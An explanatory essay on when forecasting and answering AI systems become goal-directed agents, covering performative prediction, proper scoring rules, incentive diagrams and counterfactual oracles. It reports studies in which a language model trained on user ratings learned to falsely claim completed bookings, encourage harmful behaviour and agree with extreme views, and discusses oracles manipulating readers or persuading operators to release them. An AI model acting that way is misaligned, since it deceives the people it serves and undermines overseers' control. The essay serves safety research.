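I would not read too much into this positive result. The retrained predictor also responds to roadworks, which have nothing to do with its influence. A system that only tracks how often jams occur would pass the test, and so would one that steers traffic to make its forecasts come true. Which of the two the retraining produces depends on how it scores and searches for answers.

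MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) object in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* that the definition doesn't specify what makes something a mechanism. They draw essentially the same mouse example with and without mechanism nodes, and the procedure finds an agent only in the version that has them. The picture of repeated rounds partly answers this objection, since a mechanism is then whatever stays in place long enough that the system could learn about it. Drivers' habits count, for example, but one morning's traffic jam doesn't. This helps less with a system that answers only one question.

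### Explaining a system by its goals

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a test that needs no experiments and has no formula. One can predict what a thing will do from its physical makeup, from what it was designed to do, or by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Dennett calls the last approach the intentional stance and considers it justified when it helps to predict the thing's behavior. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes the stance as increasingly useful for AI agents. For example, when an agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do.

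Treating the lookup table as an agent with beliefs and goals adds nothing, since "it prints Tuesday's number" already predicts every answer. The answers of both predictors are easier to predict by asking what an accurate forecaster would conclude from tomorrow's weather and football fixtures than by tracing the arithmetic. Both therefore count, by this test, as systems that believe things and aim at accuracy. The test separates them only if the retrained one starts to make errors that some other goal would explain.

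The usual objection is that a description can be useful without being true, and recent papers disagree about how much this matters. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that, if we take Dennett's criterion seriously, usefulness is at least good evidence of real agency. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the intentional stance as a practical strategy that implies nothing about a system's nature. A traveller can largely ignore this dispute, because if "it is trying to sell taxi rides" predicts which departure times are wrong, she should distrust those times whether or not the program has desires.

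Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, made the comparison of stances precise. They ask which is more probable given a system's inputs $x$ and outputs $y$: that it is a "device" following an input-output rule, or an "agent" pursuing a goal. With equal prior odds, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{agent} \mid x, y) = \frac{M_g(y \mid x)}{M_g(y \mid x) + M_d(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $M_d(y \mid x) = \sum_d w_d\, d(y \mid x)$ averages the probability of the outputs over possible rules $d$, and $M_g(y \mid x) = \sum_u w_u\, \pi_u(y \mid x)$ averages it over possible utilities $u$, where $\pi_u$ usually picks the best action for $u$ but sometimes errs. The weights $w$ are prior probabilities, which can be higher for simpler descriptions.

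One experiment compared agent and device explanations for the movements of a triangle on a grid with four coloured balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device explanation was overwhelmingly more probable. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, its path was about 940 times more probable under the agent explanation than under the device explanation. It also counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon that was 36 steps away. Neither explanation fit random movement well, but the probability that the triangle was a device was 92%.

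This method classifies the traffic programs the same way if they give the same answers to the same questions. A program that always gives the same seven numbers, one for each day of the week, would probably count as a device. A program that adjusts its forecasts for weather, roadworks and football as a good forecaster would would probably count as an agent pursuing accuracy, even if its forecasts came from an enormous lookup table. Orseau and colleagues accept such results. They note that the network that proposes moves in the go program AlphaGo just reacts to the board, but that "it wants to win" is a far simpler description of it than a list of its weights.

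Kenton and colleagues object that a system that makes one binary choice leaves nothing to compress, and that looking only at actual behaviour might lead us to count the pipe-blocking rock as an agent. The rock seems the weaker example, because its mechanical description is also very short and the formula accounts for that. The objection about actual behaviour is more serious for oracles. Until the drivers change their habits, no amount of forecast data can distinguish the fixed predictor from the retrained one.

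### Scoring goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues replace the verdict with a score, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It measures how much better than chance we can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it pursues a utility $\mathcal{U}$. For each achievable level of expected utility, they take the most random policy that reaches it. These policies form a set $\Pi_{\mathcal{U}}$, which covers competent and incompetent pursuers of the same goal. The score of a policy $\pi$ is

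$$\mathrm{MEG}_{\mathcal{U}}(\pi) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_{\mathcal{U}}} \mathbb{E}_\pi \left[ \sum_D \left( \log \pi'(D \mid \mathrm{Pa}_D) - \log \frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|} \right) \right],$$

where $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is what the system observes before decision $D$ and $|\mathrm{dom}(D)|$ is the number of options. In their example, a mouse sees some cheese and goes toward it 80% of the time. The best prediction has an average log-probability of $0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 = -0.50$, compared with $\ln 0.5 = -0.69$ for a coin flip, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

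We can calculate similar scores for a traffic predictor. Suppose it rains on half of mornings, and the bridge usually jams when it rains but rarely otherwise. The predictor answers "jam" if it is raining and "clear" if not.

- For accuracy on the stored records, it scores the full 0.69.
- For the traffic in those records, it scores 0, because MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system always scores zero for a goal it can't influence.
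- For preventing jams today, it scores 0 if a warning reduces the chance of a jam equally in all weather. A system with that goal would have no reason to warn more often in the rain.
- For preventing jams today, it scores 0.35 if drivers heed warnings only in the rain. The rainy-day warnings are now what a jam-preventer would issue, and the dry-day answers are no evidence either way.

The first two scores support the earlier conclusion that the fixed predictor is an agent only with respect to its loss. The score of 0.35 is a false alarm if nothing selected the answers because they reduce jams. A lookup table or a retrained predictor that gave the same answers would get the same four scores, since MEG depends on the policy and not on how the policy was produced.

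MacDermott and colleagues describe the score as evidence about a goal and suggest that interventions like Kenton's might separate true goals from spurious ones. If drivers began to heed warnings only in dry weather, a real jam-preventer would eventually move its warnings to dry days. The fixed predictor would not, so its answers would now be the worst possible for preventing jams. Its score would still be 0.35, because MEG treats reliably working against a goal the same as working for it. With a sign correction that MacDermott and colleagues mention, the score would become −0.35.

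The score also depends heavily on which variables one measures. Any deterministic system is maximally goal-directed toward its own outputs, so scoring a language model on the text it prints would be uninformative. For an answering system, the interesting goals concern what happens after someone reads the text.

### The choice of frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that every test of agency relies on choices like this. They start from four conditions: an agent has a boundary, originates its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. Judging whether a system meets any of these conditions depends on a prior commitment. For example, even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees fits the goal "set the room to 20 degrees", so we need a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful. They call the set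 of these commitments a reference frame, and leave its mathematical definition to future work.

On this view, each traffic program is an agent in some frames and not in others. The fixed predictor adapts only if the boundary includes its fitting as well as the finished program. Even with the boundary settled, people can disagree about what counts as adapting. If a language model with fixed weights changes its forecast after someone tells it that drivers have started ignoring forecasts, we could say either that it adapted to the news, as a person would, or that it applied one unchanging rule to a new input.

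Kenton and colleagues accept that their results depend on which variables the model includes, and they use a thermometer, a simple answering device, as an example. If the model includes the thermometer's blueprint, the thermometer itself and whether its reading is correct, then the blueprint is the decision and correctness is the utility. If the model omits only the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. The blueprint is still the decision if the model omits only correctness, but the thermometer then becomes the utility.

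Abel and colleagues don't settle how to choose a frame, though they suggest that Dennett's criterion of usefulness could help. The test's result depends on that choice, but the test is still useful to somebody who relies on an answer, because for her the choice isn't arbitrary. She wants to know whether her reaction helps to determine what she reads, so her model needs to include the answer, her reaction, the outcome, and the process that produced the answering system. Once she has chosen those variables, whether the policy adapts is a factual question.

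### Measuring agency in language models

Researchers have also begun to measure agency in large language models, mostly through behaviour. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) tries to separate goal-directedness from ability by measuring how fully a model uses its capabilities to achieve a given goal. Most of the models it tested, from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, were not fully goal-directed. *Math for AI safety* treats precise definitions of goals and beliefs as future work and, in the meantime, points to the time horizon, the highest task difficulty at which a system succeeds about half the time. The time horizon seems a poor guide to whether a system is an oracle, since a system could do very long calculations without having any goal for what people do with the results.

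Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose a test based on how lawyers and philosophers infer intent. It rates behaviour on purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time, and coherence. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such criteria, purely reactive behaviour with no representation of a goal gets the lowest rating for purpose. All three traffic programs would probably get that rating, including the retrained predictor, whose answers depend on their own effects. A behavioural test like this can therefore miss that dependence, which the causal test is meant to detect.

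*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that a system with the wrong goals may look helpful because helpfulness serves those goals. The paper examines models' internal representations as well as their behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues hope to use MEG in a similar way, by scoring a network against utility functions defined over its hidden states.

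## Does rewarding accurate answers give an oracle a goal?

We can't use the causal test to distinguish a predictor that tracks traffic jams from one that steers traffic, so we need to look at how training rewards answers. The standard reward for forecasts is a proper scoring rule, which gives an honest forecast the highest expected score as long as the forecast can't affect the event.

### The Brier score

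Suppose a forecaster reports a probability $p$ for some event, and let $y$ be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score charges a loss of $(p-y)^2$. If the event has probability $q$, the expected loss is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

Only the first term depends on the report, and it is smallest at $p = q$. The second term measures how unpredictable the event is, from zero for a certain event to 0.25 for a coin toss. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70% expects a loss of 0.21 from reporting 70%, and 0.25 from reporting either 50% or 90%.

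Another proper scoring rule is the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Developers train language models on an equivalent loss, as Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) note in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*.

The argument for honesty treats $q$ as a constant. In 1956, McCarthy explicitly assumed that neither the forecaster nor the person paying could influence the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) quotes him and observes that most work on scoring rules still makes this assumption.

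### When readers react

A performative prediction is one whose publication changes the probability of the event it predicts. Suppose the question is whether a town's petrol stations will run dry at the weekend. If nobody reads a forecast, the probability is 0.3. If people read a forecast $p$, the probability becomes

$$f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p,$$

because a higher number sends more of them to fill up early. This $f$ is the reaction function. An answer is self-consistent if it is still correct after people have read it, which here means $p = 0.2 + 0.5p$, so $p = 0.4$.

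To find the expected Brier loss, we put $f(p)$ in place of $q$:

$$(p - f(p))^2 + f(p)(1 - f(p)) = 0.2 + 0.1p.$$

The loss rises with $p$, so the best-scoring report is 0.

| Report | Probability once people read it | Loss from being wrong | Loss from unpredictability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.0025 | 0.2275 | 0.23 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
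| 1 | 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

A report of 0 is wrong by 20 percentage points, which adds 0.04 to the expected penalty. But the report also calms people down, and a shortage with probability 0.2 is easier to predict than one with probability 0.4, which lowers the expected penalty by 0.08. Anyone who trusts the report will think a shortage is impossible, though shortages happen one weekend in five.

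A forecaster who maximises this score need not care about petrol at all. The score favours predictable weekends, and in this town the calm ones are easiest to bring about. Elsewhere it can favour disaster. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, with the reaction function

$$f(p) = p - \tfrac{3}{2}(p - 0.1)(p - 0.6)(p - 0.9).$$

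The self-consistent answers are 10%, 60% and 90%. An honest report of 10% has an expected Brier loss of 0.09. Reporting that a run is certain makes it 94.6% likely, which gives an expected loss of 0.054, the lowest any report can achieve.

### How far the best-scoring report strays

Oesterheld and colleagues show that choosing a different scoring rule doesn't avoid this problem. A rule is strictly proper if the honest forecast scores strictly better than any other when forecasts can't influence the outcome. For every such rule, they construct a reaction function whose only self-consistent forecast doesn't get the best score. They also show that if the reaction function is drawn at random from a suitably smooth distribution, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent, leaving aside forecasts that give some outcome a probability of zero.

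They then limit how large the error can be. For the Brier score with two outcomes, their bound comes to

$$|p - f(p)| \le L\,|p - \tfrac{1}{2}|,$$

where $p$ is the best-scoring report and $L$ is the steepest slope of the reaction function. In the petrol example, $L$ is 0.5, so the bound allows an error of 0.25, and the actual error is 0.2. If people reacted less, say with $f(p) = 0.32 + 0.2p$, the self-consistent answer would still be 0.4. The best-scoring report would be about 0.367, and the shortage would then have a probability of about 0.393. Reports near one half are nearly honest because a small push there hardly changes how predictable the event is.

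For events with two outcomes, a suitable rule can bring the best report as close to the truth as we like, provided we know $L$ in advance. Oesterheld and colleagues use exponential rules, such as

$$S(p, y) = e^{50p}\left(y - p + \tfrac{1}{50}\right),$$

where $S$ is now a payment, so higher is better. In the petrol example, the best report under this rule is 0.42, and the shortage then has probability 0.41. But the same small error costs about 4,000 times as much near two thirds as it does near one half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with this kind of guarantee has stakes that vary exponentially. They point out that nobody would pay a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy in one range and a few cents in another, and that an AI trained this way might forecast badly wherever the stakes are low.

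The exponential rule also leaves the forecaster preferring some self-consistent answers to others. An honest report of $p$ scores $e^{50p}/50$ on average, so in the bank example the 90% answer gets a vastly higher score than the 10% answer. The forecaster would be almost perfectly accurate and would still have an incentive to cause the run.

With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee even approximate honesty in general. The worst-case error under any such rule has a lower bound, which for small $L$ grows at least in proportion to $L$.

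Oesterheld and colleagues also ran simulations with the Brier score and linear reaction functions. With two outcomes, the worst errors matched the bound for slopes up to 0.5. They shrank at steeper slopes, where almost any forecast is self-fulfilling. With five outcomes and 948 random reaction functions, the average distance between the best-scoring report and the resulting probabilities was 0.100, and a quarter of the cases exceeded 0.138. Because these cases used random matrices, we can infer little from the numbers about how inaccurate a real forecaster would be, but the simulations show that the problem isn't confined to specially constructed cases.

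Boeken and colleagues prove an impossibility result of their own, but they also propose a way out, which is to score an unbiased estimate of the gap between the forecast and the probabilities it leads to. This removes the reward for making events predictable. For example, suppose two similar towns read the same forecast, and let $y_1$ and $y_2$ record whether each runs out of petrol. If the towns are independent, the quantity $(p - y_1)(p - y_2)$ has an expected value of $(p - f(p))^2$, which is zero at the honest answer of 0.4 and 0.04 at a report of 0. A tanker strike that hit both towns would spoil the estimate. (Forecasts that guide a choice between several actions raise further problems, which *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) tries to solve by making forecasters compete.)

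### An incentive in a diagram

Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, reach a similar conclusion without any numbers. In their diagram of a question-answering system, the answer is a decision and the reward is a utility. The reward depends on the query, the answer and the state of the world, since these determine whether the answer was correct. The world state depends on the answer, because people read it:

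$$\text{answer} \to \text{world state} \to \text{reward}.$$

They prove that a diagram allows an incentive to influence a variable exactly when a directed path leads from that variable to the reward, once we delete any observations that are useless for the decision. The world state has such a path. It also lies downstream of the answer, so the system has both a reason to influence the world and a means of doing so. If investors trust the system, it could predict that a company will go bankrupt within a week, scare them away, and collect the reward for a correct answer. (A proposed fix, the counterfactual oracle, rewards only answers that nobody reads.)

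The diagram shows only that an incentive is possible. If the petrol example had the reaction function $f(p) = 0.4 + 0.2p$, the diagram would have the same arrows, but the best-scoring report would be the honest 0.5. The analysis also assumes a perfectly rational system, and a real one may never learn what effects its answers have.

In a companion paper, *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) omit the arrow from answer to world in their diagram of ordinary supervised learning, because the training labels are already fixed. After release, people may well react to the answers, but the system keeps behaving as if they didn't. The paper describes the utility of such a frozen system as "a kind of fiction" that still predicts its behaviour. If so, we should look for the goal in the diagram of the training process, even when the diagram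 of the released system includes an arrow from answer to world.

### Refitting a predictor to its own effects

The retrained traffic predictor falls between these cases, because its operator trains it on fixed records, but its earlier forecasts helped to produce those records. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) give a theory of such systems in *Performative Prediction*. Let $\theta$ be a model's parameters, $\ell$ its loss, and $D(\theta)$ the distribution of the data $Z$ once people have reacted to that model. A model is *performatively optimal* if it minimises the loss on the data that it brings about:

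$$\theta_{PO} = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta)}\, \ell(Z; \theta).$$

It is *performatively stable* if no other model would do better on the data that it has already brought about:

$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta_{PS})}\, \ell(Z; \theta).$$

Under the definition of optimality, trying a different $\theta$ also changes the data, whereas the definition of stability holds the data fixed while we compare models. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) explains that the data a stable predictor produces can't show that another predictor would be better.

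Operators often retrain a model on whatever data its last version produced, which Perdomo and colleagues call repeated risk minimisation. For the petrol forecast, the best fit to weekends on which people read $p_t$ is simply the frequency of shortages on those weekends, so

$$p_{t+1} = 0.2 + 0.5\,p_t.$$

If the first forecast is 0.3, the frequency before anybody read a forecast, the next three are 0.35, 0.375 and 0.3875. Each refit halves the distance to 0.4. A predictor that started at 0, the best-scoring answer, would move to 0.2, then 0.3, and also converge to 0.4.

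The refits raise the expected loss from 0.23 at the first forecast to 0.24 at the last, because each one picks the number that best describes past weekends without comparing what would have happened under different forecasts. The refitted predictor is therefore still an oracle by the definitions used here. Readers' reactions shape its answers, as the causal test detected, but nothing selects the answers for the reactions they cause.

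Refitting doesn't always converge. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does if the loss is well behaved and the data don't respond too strongly to the model, a condition that the petrol example meets. They also give an example in which it fails, which is like a bridge that everybody avoids if the forecast chance of a jam is 50% or higher and everybody uses otherwise. The bridge jams only when the forecast is below 50%, so the refits alternate between 0% and 100% forever. No self-consistent forecast exists, and the best-scoring one is exactly 50%, although the bridge then never jams.

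In another of the paper's examples, the performatively optimal model is overconfident. A coin's bias depends on a feature $X$, which is either 1 or −1. The probability of heads is $\tfrac12 + \mu X + \varepsilon\theta X$, and the model's forecast is $\tfrac12 + \theta X$. The stable model has $\theta = \mu/(1-\varepsilon)$ and the optimal one has $\theta = \mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$. If $\mu$ and $\varepsilon$ are both 0.2, the stable model forecasts 75% for a coin with $X = 1$, and heads comes up 75% of the time. The optimal model forecasts 83%, but heads comes up only 77% of the time.

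Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) argue in *Outside the Echo Chamber* for aiming at the optimal model, because stable models can have a much higher loss. They develop algorithms that minimise the loss while accounting for the model's own influence. That makes sense for a bank whose loss measures money, but when the loss measures the accuracy of an answer, such an algorithm would push the petrol forecast toward 0 and turn an oracle into an agent.

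### Experiments on hidden incentives

A developer can introduce this kind of selection by accident, by keeping whichever released predictor scores best. In a long trial, a dishonest petrol predictor that always reports 0 beats one that always reports 0.4, with a score of 0.20 against 0.24 (lower is better).

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike tested this in small simulations in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020). They call an incentive present if some behaviour would improve the score, and hidden if the learner doesn't act on it. Changing the training method can reveal a hidden incentive, even if the scoring rule stays the same.

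In one of their tests, a learner predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the intended answer is zero for both. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number has no variance in the next round. A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the squared error now and removes the first number's variance from the next round's error. In the other test, a learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its reward by half a point now and raises it by a full point in the next round. The learner is trained only on the current reward, so it should always defect.

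Ordinary training passed both tests almost every time. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, in which many learners run in parallel and copies of the best 20% regularly replace the worst 20%. With large populations, the learners often sacrificed current performance for easier rounds later.

This happened even when the replacement step came after every round, so no learner was rewarded for what happened in later rounds. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the last round, so it is receiving the benefit when the algorithm selects which learners to keep. In a related experiment, a simple learning rule without a population cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. It seems a process can select answers for their effects even if no part of it plans ahead.

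To fix this, Krueger and colleagues rotated the learners among copies of the environment, so that a learner that made the next round easier made it easier for another learner. In most settings, this reduced failures to close to the level seen in ordinary training, but with small populations and frequent replacement, the learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

The rotation did not work well in Krueger and colleagues' third experiment, which simulated a news recommender whose choices affected users' interests and which users stayed. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but users' interests and the mix of users also shifted faster. More accurate recommenders might shift users more anyway, so they compared systems at equal accuracy. Above 60% accuracy, population-based training still produced more change, and below that it produced less. This is good evidence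 of selection for consequences, but it comes from a simple simulation designed so that recommendations could change users.

### Language models trained on users' reactions

It is harder to tell whether a language model's misleading answer comes from this kind of selection. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a taxonomy of deception in language models, uses "behavioral deception" for misleading outputs that arise from statistical regularities or quirks of training rather than from optimisation toward an outcome that deception would help achieve. A model that agrees with a user's mistake might only be imitating the agreeable people in its training text. One false answer isn't enough to tell, but comparing a model before and after training on people's reactions can help.

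Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. In four settings, they repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

- In *therapy-talk*, users describe a temptation such as drug use, and some of them reward encouragement. The model learned to encourage them.
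- In *booking-assistance*, the booking tool fails, but users can't see this. The model learned to claim that it had made the booking, or to talk users out of the trip.
- In *action-advice*, users ask whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, then decide, and rate the rest of the conversation partly by how the experience went. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead.
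- In *political-questions*, users reveal their opinions. The model learned to agree even with extreme ones.

The action-advice setting is closest to the petrol forecast, because the rating depends on what the user does after reading the answer. Training on that rating therefore directly selects answers for their effects on users' behaviour. The political setting is weaker evidence, because the model already agreed with users a great deal before the experiment. That agreement could reflect imitation or the model's earlier training, so only the increase is clearly due to the ratings.

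The booking setting helps test whether the model's false confirmations were simple errors. When Williams and colleagues used another model to filter out harmful conversations before each round of training, the trained model stopped claiming that it had made bookings and more often steered users away from booking at all. Selection for good ratings easily explains why the model switched to a different behaviour that avoids the same bad rating, whereas simple error does not.

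When only 2% of the therapy users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and behaved properly with everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the model's scores on those tests but did little to reduce its harmful behaviour in therapy-talk, even when those examples made up 75% of the data.

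The model's written reasoning is less informative. In it, the model usually justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, sometimes while proposing to manipulate the user. Williams and colleagues caution that such reasoning may not reflect how the model arrives at an answer. We can classify the system without settling this, because training selected its answers by their ratings, whatever reasoning came before them.

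The main weakness of the study is that no real person took part. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the action-advice setup is unrealistic, and they could not get stable training on conversations of up to ten turns. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) partly addresses the lack of real participants with a sales task. It trained models to write product descriptions that made simulated customers more likely to buy, so this training also selected for consequences, and did so intentionally. The models also became better at getting real people to buy, so a model can learn to influence real readers without training on their reactions.

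Most commercial training on human preferences is less direct. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, developers fit a reward model to their choices, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows mathematically that whether this training makes the model agree with users more often depends on the covariance between agreement and the learned reward in the model before training. To a first approximation, agreement increases if agreeing answers get a higher average reward than the others. For example, if a model endorses a user's false belief half the time, and those answers score 0.2 higher on average, the covariance is $0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.05$. This is positive, so training makes the model agree more often.

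In this account, imitation or error can supply the first agreeable answers, and selection then makes them more common. The training selects for a predicted reaction, much as a company could print false train times based on a forecast of taxi sales. Raters who sincerely believe a false statement may be trying to reward accuracy and failing, whereas raters who just enjoy agreement are rewarding an effect on themselves. This difference matters, even though selection amplifies the agreeable answers equally in both cases.

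Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that stops agreement from increasing, a penalty on agreeing answers. The penalty removes only the advantage gained by agreeing. A model could still win approval by hiding a failed booking, since that doesn't require agreeing with anything the user believes.

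## What should an oracle say when its answer changes the outcome?

Even an oracle with no stake in its readers' behaviour can change an event by publishing a forecast of it. In the petrol example, a shortage has probability 0.3 if nobody reads a forecast and $f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p$ if people read the forecast $p$. Depending on what the user means by "the chance of a shortage", an honest oracle could answer 0.3, 0.4 or a range between the two.

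### Whether a public forecast can be correct

Long before AI, economists and philosophers argued about forecasts that affect what they predict. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, cites the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that social events could not be correctly predicted in public, and the philosopher Karl Popper, who called a prediction's influence on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect". The doubt rests on a regress. Suppose a forecaster publishes a probability of 0.3 for a shortage, and publishing it raises the probability to 0.35. Correcting the forecast to 0.35 raises the probability again, and every later correction is out of date as soon as people read it.

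Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon in the same year, replied that a correct public prediction can exist all the same. The forecaster doesn't have to make the corrections one at a time, because she can look directly for a self-consistent forecast. One always exists if the reaction function is continuous, meaning that its graph has no jumps. For a single event, let

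$$d(p) = f(p) - p.$$

The difference $f(p) - p$ can't be negative at $p = 0$, because $f(0)$ is a probability, and it can't be positive at $p = 1$, because $f(1)$ is at most 1. A continuous function that starts at or above zero and ends at or below zero must equal zero somewhere, and at that point $f(p) = p$. For events with several outcomes, the proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which says that a continuous map from a solid shape such as a triangle or a ball into itself leaves at least one point where it was.

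A correct forecast can exist even if repeated corrections never reach it. If drivers avoid a road in proportion to the forecast chance $p$ of a jam, so that the actual chance is $f(p) = 1 - p$, a forecaster who starts at 0.3 and keeps correcting will alternate between 0.7 and 0.3 forever. A forecast of 0.5 would be correct, because $f(0.5) = 0.5$.

Real reactions aren't continuous, since a town has a whole number of drivers and each either fills up early or doesn't. A self-consistent answer still exists if a higher forecast never lowers the probability. Only a downward jump can rule one out, and even then some forecast is within about half the jump's height of the resulting probability. If each driver shifts the probability by a thousandth, that error is negligible. The extreme case is the bridge that everybody avoids at a forecast of 50%, where the probability jumps from 1 to 0 and even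 the best forecast is off by about one half.

Forecasts for a whole economy are harder. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) found that in a general model of trade under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data, even if the economy is otherwise well-behaved. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, still maintained that most self-defeating predictions of social events have at least one correct version. More recently, *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* showed that accurate predictions can always be made efficiently, however they affect the data. This doesn't conflict with the bridge example, where no single number is right, because the paper's standard of accuracy is statistical.

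For an oracle that gives one probability, having several correct answers is therefore a bigger problem than having none. If the slope of the reaction function is below 1 everywhere, $d$ falls steadily and can reach zero only once. This is true of the petrol example and every continuous self-defeating forecast. Several separate answers, as in the bank-run example, require a range of forecasts where raising the forecast by one point raises the probability by more than one point.

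### Answering as if nobody will read the answer

We can avoid choosing between self-consistent answers by asking the oracle what would happen if it gave no answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a counterfactual oracle, which would report 0.3 in the petrol example. They assume a worst case in which the system inside maximises reward, is arbitrarily intelligent, wants to be released from its confinement more than anything else, and has at least one possible message that would persuade people to release it.

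Their safeguard is a random device that occasionally erases an answer before anyone sees it. After an erasure, an automatic scorer waits to see whether the shortage happens and rewards the oracle for accuracy. Otherwise the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then read the answer. If the device erases answers with probability $e$ and the scorer uses the Brier loss, the expected reward for reporting $p$ is

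$$-e\,\big[(p - 0.3)^2 + 0.21\big] + (1 - e) \times 0.$$

The best report is 0.3, whatever the value of $e$. The reaction function doesn't appear in this expression, because the oracle earns nothing on weekends when people react. It also earns nothing for a message that persuades readers to release it.

Everitt and colleagues draw this design as a "twin network", with the actual world beside a copy in which nobody reads the answer. The answer affects the actual world, but the reward depends only on the copy, so the answer can't affect the reward through its readers. The system would otherwise be an agent in this report's sense, but the design stops it from selecting answers for their effects on readers.

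The erased cases have to be informative, and this limits what users can ask. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, somebody must test the treatment after an erasure, or the scorer has nothing to measure. Users also mustn't ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first oracle could anticipate this and would then forecast a world in which people had read the second oracle's answer.

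Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate the drawback with a small neural network that learns to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Each company has an "unread profit", between 0 and 25, which it earns if nobody sees the forecast. If people see the forecast, the company earns 70% of its unread profit plus 60% of the forecast. The network's error on forecasts nobody saw fell to zero, but its published forecasts stayed wrong. For a company with an unread profit of 6, it learns to publish 6, and the company then makes $0.7 \times 6 + 0.6 \times 6 = 7.8$. Publishing the self-consistent forecast, 10.5, would make the profit 10.5. So the choice between the two kinds of answer affects how much the company earns as well as how accurate the forecast is.

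Erasure also wastes some questions and provides feedback only on those. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) proposes simulating the erasures instead. The oracle learns a model of the real world, then uses it to build a "planning world" in which people always see a blank screen. It works out which answer would be the best prediction in that world and displays that answer in the real one, so users can read every answer.

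But the system then has to predict how people behave in front of a blank screen without ever having seen them do so. Holtman suggests using occasions when people received an answer to a different question, which told them as little about the present one as a blank screen would. For the petrol forecast, these might be weekends when users asked only about trains. That seems risky, because people are more likely to ask about petrol when they already have a reason to worry. The weekends without a petrol forecast could be calmer than the one in question, which would make the oracle's answer too low. Random erasure avoids this bias because a question's chance of erasure doesn't depend on why somebody asked it.

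The deeper objection is that 0.3 applies only if nobody reads the answer. As Heitzig points out, anyone who has read the answer knows that this premise is false, and knew when she asked that it would be. A driver who wants to know whether she'll find petrol on Saturday needs the probability given that the town has read the forecast, which is 0.35. If she knows the reaction function, she can make the correction herself. But if everyone does so, they will act on 0.35, the probability of a shortage will become 0.375, and the readers will face the same regress the forecaster did.

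The counterfactual answer is more useful when someone is deciding whether to intervene. A town council considering an extra delivery wants to know how likely a shortage is if nobody does anything. Holtman notes that when we ask an oracle to identify risks, we want its predictions to turn out false because people acted on them. The council uses the 0.3 as a baseline for its decision, so it doesn't matter that the figure is no longer accurate once the council has acted.

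### Several correct answers

A self-consistent oracle answers 0.4, and the shortage then has probability 0.4. This is the only single number that a driver can take at face value. Its accuracy comes at a price, since the town runs out of petrol more often than it would after an answer of 0.3, or after no answer. (The answer of 0 that maximises the Brier score would make shortages rarer still, by misleading people.)

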